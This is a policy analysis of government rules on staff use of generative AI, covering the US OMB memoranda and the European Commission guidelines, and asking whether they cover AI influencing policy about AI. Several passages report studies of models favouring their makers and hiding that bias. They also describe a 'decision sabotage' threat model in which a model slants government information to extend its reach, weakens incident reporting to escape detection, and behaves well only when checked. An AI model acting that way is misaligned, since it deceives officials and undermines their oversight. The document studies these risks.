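# Government rules on staff use of generative AI, and whether they cover AI shaping policy about AI

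## What staff-use rules are and how AI could shape policy about AI

A staff-use rule is any memorandum, guideline, directive or contract requirement that governs how public officials use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. Most such rules date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave officials a tool that could summarise a report or draft a letter. Some of those officials write policy about AI, and that policy may apply to the tool they use or to the company that made it. Governments in Canada and the United Kingdom have already had to decide whether to use software to read the public's answers to consultations on AI. The term AI self-governance covers all cases in which AI systems influence the rules that apply to AI systems, whether or not anyone intends it.

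Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. The kind that matters most to officials is the large language model ("model" for short), which processes and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how a model produces an answer. The model breaks the request into tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the selection involves chance, the same request can produce different answers.

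The probabilities come from training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then trains it further on smaller sets of examples, and then adjusts it towards human preferences and safety requirements. The model is likely to express opinions that are common in the training text and very unlikely to express ones that are missing from it. The developer's choices affect the probabilities mainly in the later stages.

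### The forms a rule takes

Staff-use rules vary widely in how binding they are. The strictest is a binding memorandum or directive that a central body issues to all the departments it has authority over. In the United States, that body is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Such a memorandum binds each agency, which must then turn it into instructions that individual officials can follow.

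Internal guidelines address officials directly, but some are more binding than others. Australia's government said that its early "interim" guide to generative AI was not a binding position, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. The Australian Government's later *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* tells staff to follow their own agency's policy first, so officials at different agencies may work under different limits. Yet an internal guideline of Australia's Department of Finance, released under freedom of information law, says that staff "must" disclose certain uses. A document's wording is therefore a better guide to how binding it is than its title.

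Guidelines also go out of date quickly. The UK Government called its Generative AI Framework of January 2024 incomplete and replaced it with an AI Playbook. By March 2026 an AI Knowledge Hub had superseded the Playbook, according to an answer Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A procurement requirement binds the supplier through a contract that a court can enforce. Vendors to the city of Lexington, Kentucky, may not switch on new AI features without the city's consent, according to lexingtonky.news' *Off-Beat*. Contract terms cover only the tools that a government buys, so they do not apply when an official opens a free account on a public chatbot.

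A public register is a published list of the AI systems a government uses. It doesn't forbid any use, but it helps outsiders work out what to ask about. Registers usually list systems rather than documents, so an entry can show that a ministry has a summarising tool but not which briefings staff used it on.

Many governments have no staff-use rules. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by the journalist Steven Hsieh, reports that the United States has a patchwork of largely voluntary state guidelines for government use of AI, and that most cities have no standard.

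### Where a model's output can enter a policy

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make AI developers report serious incidents to a regulator, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The proposal goes through the usual steps of policymaking, which already involve AI models. Socitm, an association for people who work in public-sector technology, lists handling consultation responses, scenario modelling and policy drafting among the uses of generative AI.

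The ministry begins by gathering views. An official asks a model to look up similar laws elsewhere and suggest questions for a public consultation. The choice of questions matters, since "How can reporting avoid burdening developers?" will draw different answers from "Which incidents should the public hear about?" Companies and campaigners can also use models to write their submissions. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, thought that lobbying might be the first way AI influenced public policy, even if the software had no power-seeking goals.

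Suppose a government consultation receives 4,000 answers. Sorting and summarising them is called consultation analysis. A model can propose themes, assign each answer to one and count the results, and after that few people will look at the originals. If it files every demand for published incident reports under "general concerns about transparency", the summary loses a specific proposal even though the count is correct. The way officials use the model also shapes the evidence on which a government acts. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of reading documents with AI on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them, so the choice is left to somebody's judgement.

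Governments disagree about whether AI should help write documents such as the short briefings ministers read. In October 2026 Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of an application that searches past answers and drafts replies to parliamentary questions, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. Officials remain responsible for the final text. Irish departments forbid their staff to use AI to generate answers to members of parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government* takes a middle position. It recommends writing the briefing without AI first, because a person who has worked out the argument can defend it under challenge.

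Next the ministry compares options, say a report within three days, a report within thirty, or a voluntary code. A model can set out the advantages and drawbacks of each in seconds, but the ministry may never consider an option that the model doesn't list, such as a duty to report near misses. In a similar case in Britain, officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 spending review, which also gave £2 billion to AI, according to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). Dunn does not claim that the analysis favoured the AI funding, but AI was still part of the process that decided how much the state would spend on AI.

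Someone then drafts the rule, and its definition of "serious incident" determines how many reports the regulator will receive. Fourie and colleagues think drafting may be the policy task at which models are most capable. Dunn reports that text from a model has already entered an act of the British Parliament. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) describes rising concern in the United States that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

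In December 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of the small city of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed regulations for data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance by three votes to none. Transformer found from Spell's chat history that ChatGPT had written and edited most of it. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026) reports that the city had no documented AI policy and that nobody told the council where the text came from. Spell used a free account, so a procurement clause would not have helped. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the ordinance relied on a zoning district that Kingsland does not have,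 and that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance. Spell maintains that every ordinance gets human review, meaning that an official checks AI output before anyone uses it.

The last step is the impact assessment, an estimate of what the rule will cost and achieve. It covers how many firms would have to report, how many hours a report takes, and how much harm early warning would prevent. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm prevented, but a model will produce one that looks as reliable as the others.

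The official who reviews the draft rule compares it with the options paper, which is based on the briefing, which is based on the summary, so the check is several steps removed from the 4,000 answers. Errors that consistently push a summary or count in one direction do more damage along this chain than random errors, because they do not cancel out.

### Three senses of AI self-governance

Directional error in AI policy could have three quite different origins: unintended bias, favouritism towards the model's maker, and aims of the model's own.

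Unintended bias is the clearest way AI could shape policy about AI. A model may favour AI because its training text does, or as a side effect of later training. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models for this bias. When asked for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to take up or what company to start, the models included AI in 75% of their lists, usually in first place. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since AI may be good advice. The paper's salary test is stronger evidence. Changing only a job's title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas reported pay in the matched pairs of jobs differed by less than 3%.

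They tested no policy task, and the tilt could make a model's advice more or less favorable to the invented incident rule. The model might exaggerate what reporting would cost the industry if it overrates AI's economic promise, or exaggerate the need for reports if it overrates AI's power.

Favouritism towards the maker has a clearer direction. In the invented case, it might lead to a reporting threshold that exempts the maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own maker's controversies than of other companies', but the researchers found no such pattern for Alibaba, Meta and Google. After reading an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model said this was no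 reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The researchers chose that answer as an extreme example, so it does not show how models usually respond.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a partly different pattern. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its maker, than in OpenAI, and its answers rarely disclosed this bias. On the same question, OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Many of the effects in the study were small. Officials therefore cannot assume that a particular tool favours its maker, or rule it out based on one test.

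The cause of this preference is also unsettled. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers introduced it deliberately, caused it by accident, or did neither, and the model developed it as a flaw during training. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told a model it was a competitor's product, it preferred the competitor's company.

A model can show bias or favouritism without intending to, even if its developer deliberately trained it that way.

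In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how a model with aims of its own could influence government, which it called "decision sabotage". The model would shape the information that reaches important decision-makers to steer government action in ways that extend its own reach or serve its other interests. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had found no coherent goals of that kind in its model Claude Opus 4.6, the scheme would take strategic choices across many conversations, and governments use models in fairly restricted ways. But some of the tests behind this judgement were, in Anthropic's words, "very lightweight", and the company knows little about how governments use its models. It also wrote that its argument would be in doubt if a major government relied on a Claude model heavily enough for the model to influence high-stakes decisions.

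Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists undermining government decisions as one of eight routes to catastrophe, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The post calls many of the report's arguments "hand-wavy", partly because they rely on the absence of detected misbehaviour as evidence that there is none.

People who study catastrophic risk care about this scenario because a model could make its own misbehavior harder to catch. In the invented rule, a regulator would learn of misbehavior through incident reports, so a model could avoid detection by weakening the duty to report. Copies of the same model could also be at work in many ministries at once. A model with aims could be harder to test than faulty scales, which err in the same way whoever is looking, because it might behave well whenever it expected a check.

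### Four questions for any rule

All three would look the same to a minister, who would see only a slanted summary. How far a staff-use rule deals with any of them depends on four questions.

Rules on staff use of AI may not cover policy work. For example, a rule about automated decisions on individuals, such as who receives a benefit, may not apply to a briefing. The Irish departments set their limits by task, so it is clear how their rules apply to parliamentary answers but not necessarily to a consultation summary. The British government clearly expects staff to use AI in policy work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than 221,000 civil servants took part in a training programme that included drafting advice.

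A staff-use rule does not specifically address AI's influence on policy about AI unless it has a clause treating such policy differently from other policy, even if it covers privacy and accuracy in detail. Without that clause, the same requirements apply to a paper on AI incident reporting as to a paper on fishing quotas. The lack of a clause does not amount to permission, because the general duties still apply, and it is not necessarily an oversight.

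Does the rule treat the model or its maker as an interested party, someone who stands to gain or lose from the decision? If the ministry hired a consultant from an AI company to summarise the 4,000 answers, somebody would probably ask about the consultant's employer. A rule may or may not prompt anyone to ask about the software's maker in the same way.

Rules can require officials to record their use of AI in the file or to disclose it to the reader. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* advises agencies to build documentation of AI use into their existing procedures. The Department of Finance goes further and requires disclosure when AI-generated content significantly influences policy or advice, but it exempts routine drafting and summarising that a staff member reviews and approves. A model's summary of 4,000 consultation answers could fall under both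 the requirement and the exemption. Fourie and colleagues propose fuller disclosure as the model's contribution moves from the wording of a text to its substance. By that test, the summary needs full disclosure, since it may be the only version of the answers that the minister sees.

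## The text of the rules: United States federal memoranda

The main US rules on officials' use of AI are three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, M-25-22 covers how they buy it, and M-26-04 covers bias in the language models they buy.

### From M-24-10 to M-26-04

In March 2024 Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), under an executive order of President Biden. It required safeguards for AI that affected people's safety or rights, and told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. OMB had first published a draft, which received 208 written comments (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), few enough for staff to read every one.

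One duty in M-24-10 connected the use of AI with policy about AI by requiring chief AI officers to share relevant information with the officials working on their agency's major AI policymaking initiatives. The duty did not concern the tools those officials used, and the successor memorandum's list of officers' duties omits it.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. Brookings explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). M-25-21 directs agencies to adopt AI faster and applies safeguards to a single category, "high-impact AI".

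M-25-22 came out the same day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the memorandum's aims as a competitive American market for AI and contracts that avoid vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. Its two large exclusions, according to the law firm Covington (2025), are AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial other purposes and AI that a contractor uses incidentally.

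M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed on 11 December 2025. OMB issued eleven more memoranda over the next six months, and none of their titles on OMB's list mentions AI.

Other agencies have since added their own rules. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, set AI-specific acquisition rules that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that they include changes some industry groups had requested during a public comment period. Industry groups put their names on their comments, which makes their interests easy to see, but no name would be attached to a slant that an AI model introduced when summarizing the comments.

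### High-impact AI, agency policies and inventories

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, access to government services, health and public safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a federal loan. Writing regulations, analysing public comments and advising on policy are not on the list. The closest entry may be translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision, so an agency might have to apply stricter requirements to translating a single public comment than to summarising thousands of them.

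The list is not exhaustive, and the definition takes precedence over it. When OMB defended the similar lists in M-24-10 in 2024, it explained that risk depends too much on context for any list to cover every risky use. An agency can therefore decide that comment analysis is high-impact.

It can also decide the opposite. Human oversight does not take a use out of the category, so an agency cannot avoid the requirements merely by having an official check the output. But under a footnote in M-25-21, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

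Advice from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, shows how much discretion this leaves agencies. Pre-employment screening and hiring are on the list of presumed high-impact uses. Yet in August 2026 the office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could easily argue that a tool that summarises comments also only provides support.

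Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI. They must test the AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, write an impact assessment and have an uninvolved colleague review it, and train the staff who operate the AI. The other three practices cover human oversight, appeals and public feedback. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices.

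Testing could in principle reveal a slant towards the vendor, but M-25-21 does not direct agencies to look for one. It names effects on performance, security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also allows an agency without access to the model itself to send test data to the vendor and get the results back, which is a poor way to find out whether the model favours the vendor, though reasonable for measuring accuracy.

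A different clause covers everyday use of a chatbot. Agencies "should" develop a policy that sets terms for acceptable use of generative AI, with adequate safeguards and oversight. The deadline was 29 December 2025, after 270 days. "Should" is weaker than the "must" in the neighbouring clauses, although a table at the end of the memorandum lists the policy among every agency's actions. The clause leaves the policy's content to the agency and does not require it to cover briefings, draft rules or comment analysis. It also does not mention policy about AI.

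In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency still needed a generative AI strategy, an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report 20 common uses collectively. These include writing first drafts of documents or briefings and summarising the key points of a lengthy report.

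### Two readings of the exclusion for AI regulation

M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. Its list of exclusions begins with agencies' "regulatory actions designed to prescribe law or policy regarding non-agency uses of AI". M-24-10 contained the same clause, and M-26-04 repeats it. A federal rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would be such an action.

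On a narrow reading, the clause excludes only the content of AI regulation. OMB is telling agencies how to use AI themselves and leaves guidance on regulating companies to other documents. On a broad reading, the clause also excludes the tools officials use to write the regulation, so an official drafting a rule for AI developers could use a model without following the memorandum.

If the broad reading is right, the memoranda specifically address AI policy and give it less protection than they give a rule on truck brakes.

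There are two arguments for the broad reading of the regulatory exclusion. First, a regulatory action is a process as well as a text, and the process includes collecting comments and drafting. It would be strange for the memorandum to govern the software used in that process but not the process itself. Second, the next exclusion covers assessments of an AI application whose provider is a possible target of enforcement. A footnote explains that AI is out of scope when it is the target, but in scope when an agency uses it to carry out the enforcement. The regulatory exclusion has no such footnote, and a lawyer could argue that OMB would have added one if it had wanted the same distinction for regulation.

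The evidence for the narrow reading is stronger, starting with the clause's wording. The clause excludes "regulatory actions" rather than AI used in those actions. When OMB meant to exclude a use of AI, it said so. The same list excludes the "use of AI to carry out basic research", and a separate paragraph excludes AI used as a component of a national security system.

The regulatory clause has its own footnote, which OMB added in 2025. It refers agencies to M-21-06, a 2020 memorandum on how to regulate AI outside the federal government. M-21-06 is a natural source of advice on what an AI rule should contain, but not on which software to write it with. The example in the enforcement footnote draws a similar distinction. The memorandum containing these footnotes does not cover an agency that examines an AI tool to see whether the tool breaks the law, but it does cover an agency that uses the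 same tool to examine somebody else. This distinction between AI as the subject of government action and AI as its instrument applies equally well to regulation.

OMB's inventory instructions exempt national security systems, the intelligence community and some research, but not AI that agencies use to write AI regulation. This is some further evidence that M-25-21 covers such use, but it is limited because a statute and an earlier executive order also require the inventory, so agencies might have to list a tool even if M-25-21 did not cover it.

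The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, and an agency that uses a model to write rules for AI developers should follow M-25-21. But the memorandum never states this outright, so an agency that wants fewer requirements could argue otherwise.

The answer matters less in M-26-04, which repeats the clause without either footnote. Its requirements apply to any language model an agency procures, however the agency uses it. If a department buys a model for general office work, the contract terms still apply when someone uses it to work on an AI rule. The broad reading could matter only for a model an agency bought specifically for writing AI regulation.

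### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

M-26-04 carries out Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two principles for the language models that the government buys:

- Truth-seeking: a model must give truthful answers when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
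- Ideological neutrality: a model must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its output, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts, before extending them at the latest. Under the memorandum, agencies are to make the relevant terms material to the contract, which gives them grounds to terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

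Vendors have to disclose information at one of two levels. At the minimum level, an agency must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document or "card" about the model, the system or the data, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. If an agency thinks its planned use calls for more, it can move to the enhanced level and ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor altered the model to comply with another government's regulations.

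The last two items show that OMB has considered at least foreign influence on a model's answers. None of the items covers the vendor's own stake in American policy. The list includes bias evaluations, so an agency could still request a test of how the model discusses its maker, but the list does not specify one.

If a model's summary understates how many people want AI developers to report incidents faster, it is false and so breaches the truth-seeking principle, whether the cause is bias in the training text or favouritism towards the model's maker. An inflated estimate would breach it too, like those Trabelsi and colleagues found when models predicted salaries for AI jobs. OMB seems to view summaries the same way. A footnote in M-26-04 gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality.

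A slant in emphasis is harder to classify. A summary might report every theme accurately but spend three paragraphs on developers' costs and one sentence on public safety. The word "objectivity" could cover this, but the memorandum gives no way to measure objectivity, and a vendor could reasonably reply that the developers' comments were longer.

Ideological neutrality does not fit either kind of slant well. A company's wish for lighter regulation is a commercial interest, which is hard to call a dogma. The ban on encoding judgements covers only what developers do intentionally, so it does not cover a preference for AI that a model picked up by accident. The memorandum's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics. To find favouritism, an agency would need different pairs, such as the same news story about the vendor and about its competitor. Finke and Casper tried something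 close to this.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The process depends on staff noticing violations, and an official who reads an entire summary of comments will not see that it leaves out 300 of them. The vendor must also offer a feedback channel, which can be a general inbox, so a complaint that a model favours its maker may go to the maker. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the reports they receive.

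Agencies need not apply the principles to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should check such models before use. The principles also do not cover an official's free chatbot account. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### One summary of comments, clause by clause

Suppose a federal agency proposes the invented incident-reporting rule, with a three-day deadline, and an official uses a model to summarise the 4,000 comments on it. The company that made the model is one of those that would have to report incidents.

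Whether this is high-impact AI depends on the effect of the decision and on the summary's role in it. The effect is probably large enough, because the rule would be binding and would significantly affect public safety if early reports stop attacks on hospitals. It is harder to tell whether the summary is "a principal basis" for the decision. If the agency changes the deadline from three days to thirty because the summary reports widespread opposition, and nobody has read the originals, the summary looks like a principal basis for the change. But the agency can answer that it also relied on its economists, its lawyers and its own judgement. Because comment analysis is not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, the agency can leave it out of the category without sending its chief AI officer the written explanation that a listed use would require.

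The agency must include the tool in its inventory, but if the official used an ordinary commercial product, the agency might report it collectively, as a tool for summarising lengthy reports, rather than as a separate entry. However, a set of 4,000 comments is not quite a report, and OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure whether to report a use. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that agencies have reported tools for sorting public comments, and that the Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

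Even a separate entry would describe the tool's purpose, outputs and vendor, but not which rules staff had used it on. FedScoop reported that agencies gave no category for a significant portion of their uses in the 2025 inventory.

If the agency hires a contractor to handle the comments, even less may apply. M-26-04 excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, for administrative purposes and by its own choice. A contractor that runs the comments through a chatbot without being asked to might claim this exclusion. The agency could object that this use is not incidental, because summarising the comments is the job itself.

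Neither M-25-21 nor M-26-04 requires the agency to tell the commenters, or the agency head who reads the summary, that a model wrote it. The agency may, however, have to keep the summary as a federal record. On 21 August 2026, William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The output probably becomes one if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. A summary that staff circulate and rely on in a decision would meet this test.

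The prompts are less likely to survive. They are probably records only if the agency saves them and staff circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond their own convenience. Uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts may not count as records, and agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. An investigator might later find the summary but not the prompt that produced it. Because models tend to give the answers users seem to want, Ascher recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output should also see the prompts, to check whether their wording led the model to its answer.

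Administrative law gives the agency a stronger reason to be careful than the memoranda do. An agency must respond adequately to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency does not. Ascher argues that officials should not use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work themselves, but is unsure whether this rules out using one on large sets of comments. Ascher suggests that agencies could test the model on comments that staff have already analysed, or compare its summary with a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant.

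A sample may not reveal a slant, however. Suppose the model misfiles 5% of the comments, always in the developers' favour, and an official checks 40 at random. The official would find two mistakes on average, and none about one time in eight. Two mistakes in the same direction could easily be chance, but across all 4,000 comments the model would misfile 200. A test on old comments could use far more examples, but if those comments were about aviation or farming, it would not show how the model treats comments on its own maker.

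### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing them, one attendee recalled. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

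In the demonstration, the presenter typed in some keywords and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. It is unclear whether other agencies will follow. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no wider plan.

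ProPublica found that the administration's main AI documents, including Vought's April 2025 memorandum, did not explicitly call for using AI to write regulations. M-25-21 does not forbid it either. The case for classifying this use as high-impact is stronger than the case for classifying comment summaries that way, since aviation rules affect human safety and most of the text would come from the model. The department could still argue that officials decide what the rule should do and that the model only words it. If that argument succeeds, the inventory instructions would let the department report the tool in a collective entry for first drafts, which would also cover press releases.

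None of the rules that ProPublica describes is about AI. But the department also regulates self-driving cars, and Waymo, a company that operates them, has the same parent company as Google. If the department used Gemini to draft a rule on self-driving cars, a Google model would be helping to write the law for a sister company's AI. Such a rule would concern non-agency uses of AI, so the exclusion clause would apply to it. Whether the department had to follow M-25-21 would then depend on whether the clause is read narrowly or broadly.

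### What the memoranda require for AI policy

The memoranda cover policy work. M-25-21 recognises risks even where AI "merely informs" a decision, and even where the people making it are unaware of the AI's influence. A slanted AI-written summary fits this description. But the passage explains how risks arise and imposes no safeguards, which depend on the narrower definition of high-impact AI.

M-25-21 and M-26-04 both exempt policy about AI if the exclusion is read broadly, but treat it like any other policy if the exclusion is read narrowly.

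M-25-21 and M-25-22 address the vendor's interests only as a seller. M-25-21 advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in, and to stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission. M-26-04 also addresses the risk that a developer might build an ideology into a model. Neither M-25-21 nor M-26-04 tells agencies to ask whether the vendor would gain or lose from a policy that its model helps write, although separate conflict-of-interest rules apply to contractors.

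Disclosure is similarly incomplete. Agencies must list their tools and keep some of the output, but they need not tell readers of a particular briefing or rule that a model helped write it. Individual inventory entries include the vendor's name, if there is one. A member of the public could compare that name with the companies the agency regulates to find out whether it uses a model from a company it is writing rules for. The inventory form does not require the agency to make that comparison.

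## The text of the rules: European Commission staff guidelines

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against the companies that make the most powerful models. Its staff can use some of those companies' models at work. The Commission's best-known rules on staff use of AI are three pages long and, unlike OMB's memoranda, are addressed to the staff themselves.

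### Five rules for public chatbots

The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* apply to officials, temporary staff, experts on loan from national governments, and contractors. Unlike M-26-04, they have no exception for a contractor's incidental use. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*, a Commission board adopted the guidelines on 27 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT.

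The guidelines contain five rules:

1. Staff must never give a public AI tool personal data, or any information that is not already public. The tool's provider receives whatever a user types and may use it to generate answers that other people see.
2. Staff should always check answers for bias and factual errors. Poor training data can make a model's answers wrong or biased, and so can "biases deliberately built in the algorithm". Developers are not always open about their data and methods.
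3. Staff should always check whether an answer infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights. Models may have trained on protected works, and can reproduce passages without naming the author.
4. Staff must never directly copy a model's output into public documents, "notably legally binding ones".
5. Staff should never rely on these tools for critical and time-sensitive processes, because the tools can be slow or unavailable.

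The Commission gave no separate reason for Rule 4. The rule comes right after the discussion of copyright, so the main worry was probably that the Commission might publish somebody else's sentences as its own. An official who rewrites a model's paragraph in their own words has mostly solved the copyright problem and arguably obeyed the rule, but the paragraph's argument still comes from the model.

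If the Commission were proposing the invented rule on AI incident reports, Rule 4 would forbid an official from pasting ChatGPT's definition of "serious incident" into the proposal. The same rule would have ruled out what happened in Kingsland, where ChatGPT wrote most of an ordinance. But the official could still ask ChatGPT for five definitions, choose one and reword it. The rule also does not apply to an internal briefing for a commissioner, and the guidelines name writing briefings and summarising citizen consultations as promising uses of generative AI.

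Rule 1 may limit AI's influence on policy more than Rule 4 does, although Rule 1 is meant to protect confidentiality. It bars staff from pasting an unpublished draft law into a chatbot. Consultation answers often contain names, which staff would have to remove first. Staff can still ask open questions that reveal nothing confidential, such as how governments should make AI developers report incidents, but these questions give the model the most freedom to frame the issue.

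The guidelines' warning about deliberate bias is broader than M-26-04's ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgements, because it could cover a bias in favour of the developer's business. But the guidelines leave each official to find such a bias, and they say that developers' secrecy makes a model's reliability hard to assess. An official with a single summary has nothing to compare it with, whereas Finke and Casper could compare answers about different companies.

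### The 2025 revision and related guides

The Commission has since revised the guidelines. The title of an access-to-documents request, Le Borgne's *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, dates the revision to July 2025, but a Commission spokesperson said May. In response to the request (case 2025/5840), the Commission released ten documents, which include the revised guide for staff, a guide for managers and one on procurement. Others cover open-source software, energy use, data management and handling sensitive but unclassified information.

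None of the ten titles mentions policymaking or the regulation of AI, and the staff guide's title still refers to "online available" tools, but titles are weak evidence of what a document contains. The five rules above come from the 2023 guide, and the text of the revised guide could not be read to see what changed.

### What governs the Commission's own tools

The 2023 guidelines do not cover tools that the Commission develops or controls, which it assesses case by case under its ordinary procedures for IT systems. This exclusion has become more important as the Commission has built its own tools.

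In October 2024 the Commission released a pilot version of GPT@EC, a chatbot that helps staff draft texts and summarise documents. GPT@EC can process internal information without sharing it with outside parties, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches a new general-purpose AI tool* (2024). This makes the confidentiality problem behind Rule 1 much smaller. An official who could not show ChatGPT an unpublished draft might be able to give it to GPT@EC, along with the options paper and all 4,000 consultation answers. By October 2025 all staff could use the tool and other Commission software could connect to it, according to the annexes to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025).

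Rule 4, at least in its 2023 form, does not apply to GPT@EC either. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, advises its authors on using GPT@EC to write and update public articles. It tells them to follow the Commission's AI guidelines and warns that the tool cannot read data correctly.

Commission representatives told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration by EU institutions, that the main framework for internal tools is a January 2024 communication, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Commission*. In it, the European Commission (2024) promised to classify its AI systems by risk, keep a register of them and write further guidelines. A steering group drafts the guidelines, and a separate board for technology and cybersecurity oversees investments. The communication mostly sets out who will do what, and contains few rules that an official could follow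 while writing a briefing.

The communication goes much further than the 2023 guidelines in the policy work it foresees for AI. Potential uses include carrying out impact assessments of major legal proposals, comparing new laws with those elsewhere, supporting negotiations over legislation, and drafting early versions of non-sensitive briefings and reports. The communication lists bias in "information and work processes" among the risks of AI, but attaches no special condition to work on AI policy.

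The promised register exists but is internal, so outsiders cannot use it to look up a tool's vendor, as they can with the US inventories.

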